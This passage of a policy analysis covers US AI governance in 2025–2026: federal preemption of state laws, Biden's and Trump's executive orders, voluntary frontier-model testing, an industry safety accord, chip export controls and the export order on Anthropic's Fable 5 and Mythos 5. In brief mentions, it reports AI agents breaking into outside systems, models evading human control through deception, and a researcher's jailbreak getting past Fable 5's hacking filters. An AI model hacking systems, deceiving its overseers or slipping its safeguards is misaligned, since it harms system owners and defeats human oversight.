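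Outside frontier safety, states have continued to protect individuals. Lau and colleagues reported that Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on his final day for signing bills in September 2026. The act bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. He had already signed 13 bills on children's online safety that month. Protections against discrimination have fared worse. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic bias in 2024, then replaced it with a version that Bullock calls more business-friendly.

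### Preemption, 2025 to 2026

National security arguments threatened existing safety law most directly in the debate over federal preemption. The House put its ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in a budget bill, and Cruz rewrote it in the Senate so that states with AI rules would risk losing federal broadband money. Supporters cited competition with China. Opponents, including many Republican governors and state attorneys general, cited child safety, artists' rights over their voices and the powers of the states. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee accepted a compromise with Cruz, then soon abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

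The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Still, although a committee chairman and much of the industry backed the China argument, senators from both parties found the objections about children more persuasive, or at least safer to repeat.

That November, Republicans were again "shopping language" to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The defence bill was the obvious place to put it because that bill passes more reliably than any other, but negotiators left preemption out, even though the proposal had a national security rationale and the president's support.

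Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened states with the loss of some federal funds. The order presented American dominance in AI as a matter of national and economic security. The only state law it named as a bad example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers. Here an official did use a security argument against a measure that protects individuals. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI rules than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

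An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the White House still needed Congress. In a later legislative framework, it said that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* adds that the framework would leave states free to protect children, prevent fraud and set rules for their own use of AI. The administration apparently chose these exemptions in response to the Senate vote. EPIC, the group that sued the NSCAI, has opposed every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

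Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was the first serious offer of federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office acknowledged that this would override a California law requiring summaries of training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

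Bullock argues that courts would read the clause more widely. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state rule on how chatbots treat children if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock therefore opposed the draft as written, though he admired its safety provisions. The Democrats' House AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

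The July bill would restrict states much less. It would stop them only from imposing new obligations on the subjects it regulates, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. State laws on children and on those who deploy AI would remain in force. The Senate negotiators' September draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, objected to overriding them if the federal standard was weak.

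According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won the midterms with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had influenced their vote. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Neither the MONITOR Act nor Trahan's revised bill would preempt stronger state laws, and Obernolte, who had wanted preemption from the start, had not formally joined the revision.

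Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz will lose his chairmanship when Republicans lose their majority. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard but will not end the variety of state laws. Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

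## Executive orders and voluntary agreements in the United States

While Congress debated, two presidents made AI safety policy without new legislation. An executive order or presidential memorandum instructs federal agencies and lasts until a president revokes it. It can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. The presidency changed parties when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden on 20 January 2025, while the developers, their models and the rivalry with China stayed the same. If a security argument protects a proposal from partisan politics, the parts of Biden's policy that rested on security should have survived while the rest was dropped.

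### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its eight principles cover safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership. Biden listed national security as one concern among several, after fraud, discrimination and harm to workers.

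Only one part of the order created substantial new duties for developers. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Biden used it to require reports from anyone developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping amateurs to make CBRN weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to report:

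- how they were training the model and protecting the training from attack,
- who held the model weights and how they guarded them,
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

There was no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was, so Biden's executive order used computing power as a substitute. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days. The order is no longer in force, but the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act also starts at 10²⁶ operations.

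In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the threshold would have to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting.

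Because the Defense Production Act is about defence, the bureau had to explain why the safety tests of a commercial chatbot mattered to the armed forces. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, tanks and radar. It said that an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, a poorly protected one could be sabotaged, and the government needed to know what an enemy might do with either. Here officials used a security argument to fit a safety policy to an existing law, so they did not need to win a vote. The drawback was that the same law made the companies' reports confidential, so the public would not have learned the test results.

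Biden had no comparable power for the sections on workers, civil rights and consumers. He told the Labor Department to write principles for employers and guidance on hiring software for federal contractors, but his order put no new duties on companies that sold biased hiring software. He told the housing department to explain how fair housing law applied to tenant-screening software, and the health department to plan for automated benefits systems, including ways to appeal to a human. He could only "encourage" independent regulators to act. His definition of red-teaming mentioned discriminatory outputs, but the tests that companies had to report from the start concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication.

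Even under a president who cared about both security and civil rights, the security measures were stronger, because Congress had given presidents much broader power to demand information for defence.

### The 2024 memorandum and its limits on government use

In October 2024 Biden signed a second major AI document, entirely about national security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST a year earlier. Within 180 days, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release, checking whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could behave autonomously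 in harmful ways. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks. "As appropriate", the institute's voluntary tests would also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), limited what the military and intelligence agencies could do with AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human in the loop for any action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

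Other uses counted as "high impact", such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for these, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions for up to a year at a time, but not the outright bans. Each department would publish its number of waivers every year.

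NSM-25 is stronger evidence than the Pentagon's AI principles that security framing can coexist with concern for civil rights. Officials justified the memorandum by citing competition with rival states, but they still included more specific rules on biased AI than Congress has passed for private companies. Like the principles, though, the rules covered only the government's own systems.

### What survived the change of party

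Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, as he had promised during the campaign. Executive Order 14148 cancelled it along with dozens of Biden's other orders. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Kevin Frazier (2025) predicted that the new administration would care less about safeguards and more about development. But much of the work that Executive Order 14110 required was already finished. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

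Commerce had only proposed its reporting rule when the instruction behind it was revoked, so companies did not yet have a permanent obligation to report. The requirement ended even though it had the most explicit national security rationale of any part of the order.

Three days later Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the old order, and a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House published the plan in July 2025. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists removing "red tape" first among the plan's initiatives, but also includes an "evaluations ecosystem" for testing AI. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The day the plan was published, Trump also told agencies to buy only language models free of what he called "woke"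 ideology.

The AI Safety Institute also survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements, concentrating on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but would no longer work on discrimination or privacy. It would also examine foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and resist what the department considered burdensome regulation by other governments.

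The table lists the measures in Biden's orders and their status at the end of 2025. It leaves out chip controls because the Commerce Department sets them through its export rules.

| Measure | Under Biden's orders | End of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Compulsory reports of companies' own tests; voluntary government tests | Voluntary government tests | Narrowed |
| Security of model weights | Compulsory reports on how companies guard them | Advice and voluntary cooperation | Narrowed |
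| Protection against discrimination and surveillance | Guidance on hiring, housing and benefits; banned uses for security agencies | Order behind the guidance revoked; bans formally in force | Mostly dropped |
| Human control over weapons | Directive 3000.09; a human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Same rules | Kept |
| Incident reporting, licensing, published safety plans, developer liability | No general duty on developers | No general duty on developers | Never ordered |

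Under Trump, voluntary testing for weapons and hacking risks continued, but compulsory reporting on the same dangers ended. Testing for discrimination had also been voluntary, and it ended by the summer. A safety measure apparently needed both a security purpose and a company's consent to survive.

One small case outside the nine measures fits this pattern. Biden had ordered a framework for companies that make synthetic DNA to check whether a customer was ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework rather than abolish it. The framework relied mainly on a condition attached to federal research money, which binds only recipients.

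The comparison suggests at most that a security purpose helped a voluntary programme survive a hostile president. It does not show that security concerns crowded out civil rights. Executive Order 14148 also revoked Biden's orders on racial equity, one of which he had cited in the AI order's civil rights section. The fight over equity was much older and broader than AI policy, and Trump would very likely have dropped the civil rights provisions even without concern about China.

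### The orders of June 2026

For over a year after the revocation, the administration left frontier testing mainly to CAISI. After Mythos, officials drafted a new order. Under the May version, developers would have voluntarily given the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before giving them to other partners. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May, but dropped it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports.

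He signed a smaller version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the White House cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, after some people in industry had pushed for 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that decides whether drugs may go on sale.

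*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the government to develop classified benchmarks of how well models can hack. The NSA director decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners, so that operators of power grids or banks, for example, can fix their systems before attackers get the same tools.

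The 30 days therefore run before the model's early release to partners, and the public release may come later. The order does not let the government delay either release. Section 3(c) states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Trump's order covers a much narrower range of dangers than Biden's did. Only "advanced cyber capabilities" count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or deceive its operators, would not qualify on those grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety towards AI security, meaning the protection of systems from attack. It also warns that major developers might not take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find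 the risks. A store of sensitive details about the best models would also attract hackers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that Trump left out a national standard for reporting and disclosure, which his administration had raised only six months before.

On 5 June Trump also replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSM-25 had outlasted Biden's main AI order by more than 16 months, perhaps because much of it was about adopting AI faster, which Trump also wanted. The new memorandum rescinds NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which includes the framework of banned and high-impact uses.

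NSPM-11 replaces the specific bans with a general promise that security agencies will not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This does not restrict lawful surveillance, which Anthropic had objected to in its dispute with the Pentagon. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service". *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published by the military website Small Wars Journal, describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

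Officials under Biden needed a waiver to skip a safety precaution, whereas agencies under Trump need one to keep a supplier that repeatedly acts against the new policy. Without a waiver, they must generally end the supplier's contracts. Under the policy, no supplier may be able to disable or restrict a system the military depends on, so a company that insists on safety conditions for its model could be among the suppliers affected.

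Trump kept some safeguards. Security agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must write standard methods for testing it. Officials were also given 90 days to produce a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The policy should follow, as far as appropriate, the administration's rules for civilian agencies, which still require risk assessments, testing and human oversight for decisions that seriously affect people. Biden had required companies to report how they protected their model weights. Trump's memorandum offers willing private developers help protecting them from theft, including threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and staff vetting.

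The requirement for a human decision on nuclear weapons is an exception. The 2024 framework's version lapsed when NSM-25 was rescinded, but Congress had already written a similar principle into the fiscal 2025 defence act, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum.

### The August framework and the September accord

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would see a draft at a meeting with the National Cyber Director's office the next day. The White House had published nothing about how companies would submit models, how the government would test them or what it might recommend afterwards. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information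 about the framework.

The NSA can reasonably keep its benchmark questions secret, because hackers could learn from them which attacks worry the agency, and a developer could train its model to fail them. These reasons do not apply to the basic rules, such as how long a test takes or whether a company can appeal the result. The government also took steps that the voluntary framework did not describe. According to SiliconANGLE, the White House had recently told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. In June it had used export controls against Anthropic, ten days after disclaiming any power to license.

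The next agreement responded to a different fear, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. Trump met the heads of the main developers on 29 September, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points: internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models hacking other systems, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to review the company's progress.

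The accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Alex Pascal, who runs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The companies set dates on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards and, in the White House's words, "aim" to have the board committee meet (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the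 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it received no report for a year.

These commitments cover ground that the June order left out. Outside audits and board reviews are closer to California's and Illinois's laws than to an NSA benchmark, and they can be justified without a foreign threat. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees them as chair of the task force, even though the problem they address is companies losing control of their own products.

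### Did security bring testing back, or take it away from Congress?

People who credit the security argument can point to the officials who changed course. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial system persuaded White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to help reopen contact with Anthropic. Defence Secretary Hegseth, who had put speed first in January, was lobbying for tighter restrictions on frontier models by May, according to IAPP. He was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so his motives may have been mixed. An analysis on Mondaq calls the June order a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything it thought would slow innovation, and attributes the change to new models.

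*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before deployment. This overlooks CAISI, which had continued testing models under voluntary agreements. Security concerns probably brought testing back to the White House's attention, and they brought in the NSA and the Treasury. They did not restore the legal duty to report that Trump abolished in 2025.

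A security argument also made the order smaller. Trump cited competition with China as his reason for dropping the May draft, and the version he signed offered the government a third of the time the draft had. The September accord addressed the danger of American models escaping their companies' control, and it was also voluntary. Whether or not the threat was foreign, the president stopped short of requiring companies to comply. His opposition to regulation explains that limit better than any difference in how people described the problem.

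Critics are more concerned with who makes the decisions. Axios calls the mixture of export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing rules a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without published standards. On this view, treating AI safety as a security matter let the White House take control of it from Congress.

Biden also bypassed Congress, by using a 1950 law to regulate AI, but his Commerce Department published its proposed rule, explained its legal reasoning and gave anyone a month to object. Under Trump, the NSA's director sets the threshold using classified tests, and companies saw the draft framework before the public did. This deprives legislators of useful information. Most senators cannot see what the testers found in the first few months, which would help them decide whether 30 days is enough time to test a model.

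It is harder to show that Congress would otherwise have acted. Axios itself described Capitol Hill as "frozen" on AI in June, before the framework existed. Legislators also kept writing bills after the June orders, and some wrote stricter ones. Congress can also still refuse funding. The Congressional Research Service found that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the new clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities. The service suggests legislators consider whether to replace voluntary testing with a federal requirement.

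The accord probably weakened the case for a law more than the secret framework did, since opponents could cite it. Duball calls it a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose. On the same occasion, Speaker Johnson dismissed the House's earlier AI proposals as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. But he had opposed a vote before the companies signed anything, so the accord only gave him a better excuse.

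All the 2026 measures can be easily undone, as Biden's were. A new president could cancel the testing framework on the first day in office, and the companies can abandon the accord without breaking any law.

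## Export controls on chips and models

Unlike voluntary accords, export controls are binding on companies, and violating them can be a crime. In June 2026 the US government used export law to take two frontier models off the market. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, in the same defence bill that created the NSCAI, to control goods and know-how that foreign armies might use, without such models in mind.

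### Lists, licences and letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. They cover "dual-use" items, which are civilian products, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses. BIS keeps a list of the sensitive ones and gives each a number. An item's number and destination usually determine whether the sale needs a licence. Other rules depend on the customer, so a part that needs no licence when sold to a carmaker can need one when sold to a missile factory.

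If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, U.S. export regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

BIS can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for something the published rules allow. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, the department has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly, usually about sales of chips and chipmaking tools to particular Chinese buyers, and a public rule often follows. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI, received a letter about its best processors, and BIS published a general rule that October.

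The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments, and it closes the normal route for challenging an agency in court. Supporters usually argue that foreign buyers would use any delay to stock up. Officials have to give a national security or foreign policy reason for a control, but they don't have to persuade legislators of it.

The same law lets officials act only on dangers that involve foreigners. They cannot use it against an American landlord's biased screening software or against an American criminal who asks a model for help with a cyberattack.

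### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data. It also covered tools for making advanced chips. BIS said that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons of mass destruction and run surveillance. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data slowly enough to fall just under the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so that computing power alone could trigger the control, and required licences for sales to about forty more countries that might pass chips on to China.

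It is hard to call either rule a safety measure like a test or an audit, since neither placed requirements on American developers. Some safety advocates support chip controls anyway. Frontier training needs so many chips that a government which controls the supply can limit how many developers reach the frontier, and a few developers are easier to watch than many. But these rules limited only China's developers. They may have given American companies more time, but they did not require the companies to use it for safety.

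The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, had more to do with safety. It sorted countries into close allies that could buy chips fairly freely, rivals that could buy almost none, and a large middle group whose purchases were capped. It also put some model weights on the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, but only if the developer kept the weights private. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the rule left out open-weight models because nobody can contain them after publication.

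Data centre operators abroad had to meet security standards to get the rule's easier terms. BIS justified the controls on weights on the grounds that advanced models might help with weapons and cyberattacks. This is close to what supporters of the security argument hope for, because officials worried about China would have made protecting weights a legal duty, at least for exports.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, a law firm's guide for clients, predicted that enough of the rule would survive for companies to start planning, because the geopolitical threats behind it had not changed with the president. The forecast was sensible, but on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Lawyers still describe the status of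 4E091 differently, though in practice no company had to follow it. Reddie writes that BIS does not enforce it, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as gone.

The part of export policy that would have bound American developers was dropped, while the controls aimed directly at China remained in force. In December 2025, however, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip well above the old limits, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. It is odd to relax a control for a share of the revenue if its purpose is safety, or even a lead over China.

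### Bills to put chip controls into statute

BIS can loosen a control as quickly as it imposes one, and legislators who disliked the president's deals tried to write the limits into law.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones | Dropped from the fiscal 2026 NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over the internet | Passed the House in January 2026 |
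| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department | Introduced in June 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equals to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | In the House's final fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | In the House's final fiscal 2027 NDAA |
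| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar rules | In the House's final fiscal 2027 NDAA |

The Remote Access Security Act and the Cloud Security Act respond to a gap in export law, which has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may therefore be able to rent one. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who sponsored the cloud bill with the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, has described rivals as "simply renting what they can't buy" (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). His bill would only invite cloud companies to report such customers. The AI Overwatch Act would go further by also targeting Chinese AI companies that reach advanced chips through data centres in other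 countries, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the three bills within days. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, had made much the same argument about China for the GAIN AI Act in 2025, when Nvidia, backed by the White House, lobbied against him. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million to defeat his bill. Huang told the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

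A scandal had weakened Huang by then. In November, his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, an executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, had become public. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips, and US officials allege that she is a Chinese spy. Prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips, which the company denies. According to the Business Times, the criticism of Huang and Nvidia pushed legislators to back the package.

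The dates support only part of that account. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move to put all three bills into the defence bill in July, four months before the scandal. Faisal adds that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them by December, and that only Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate banking committee, had yet to approve. He did so shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. The scandal probably removed the last obstacle to a package that already had wide support.

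The choice of bill also mattered. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending in the defence bill and will have to sign almost anything attached to it. This was also true in 2025, when the amendment failed.

The security argument was not enough to pass chip controls, although it is difficult to imagine them without it. At the December hearing, both parties used it for the same purpose, which is unusual for an AI bill. Scott opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

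Location tracking is the part of the package that could do the most for safety, because a regulator trying to find out who was training a dangerous model would need to know where the chips were. But the bill is meant to catch smugglers, and it doesn't assign anyone to monitor what the chips compute. Days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

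### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. That month Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters to block hacking requests, and gave selected partners Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards. Reddie traces the export control order to a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researcher found a way past Fable 5's filters, known as a "jailbreak", and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

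Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

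On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its foreign employees lost access too, and Rozenshtein notes that they included some of the researchers who might have fixed the fault. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff are mostly foreigners under American law. Restricting access by nationality was a clumsy way to improve safety, because an American hacker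 could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Russian one, and the order shut out people whose work was to find such weaknesses.

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

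The government and the company then negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and its own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" and recorded a commitment from Anthropic to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) points out that he did not spell out this commitment. On 30 June he lifted the order altogether. Fable 5 was back in public use worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working out with officials which other organisations, including foreign ones, could have Mythos 5.

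OpenAI never received such a letter, but it released GPT-5.6 under restrictions on the same day that Lutnick eased those on Mythos. It said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the company also said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a general release.

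### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to customers' use of the model. A company that sends the weights abroad has exported technology, and one that lets a foreign engineer in California handle them has probably made a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Lutnick's order covers customers within the United States only if that exchange "releases" the model's technology to them.

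A Harvard Law Review piece argues that this is a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, which a computer produces from the readable source code programmers write. People mostly can't read object code, but an expert can work backwards from it with enough effort.

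The government's best reply is that if a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then access over time starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Anthropic has made this argument easier to make by accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of distillation. Still, distillation is a laborious way to extract the technology, much like working backwards from object code, and almost no customer attempts it.

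Rozenshtein, a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, suggests a different basis for the order. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so an answer that helps someone build one might itself be a controlled export. But Lutnick applied the requirement to the two models by name and did not say which controlled items their answers would help to make. The theory would justify blocking certain answers. To justify barring a French student from asking for help with an essay, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from harmless ones, which was in dispute.

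The provisions that Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadians. The other is closer because it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but it still requires an export. The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use. The vote isn't conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove a doubt.

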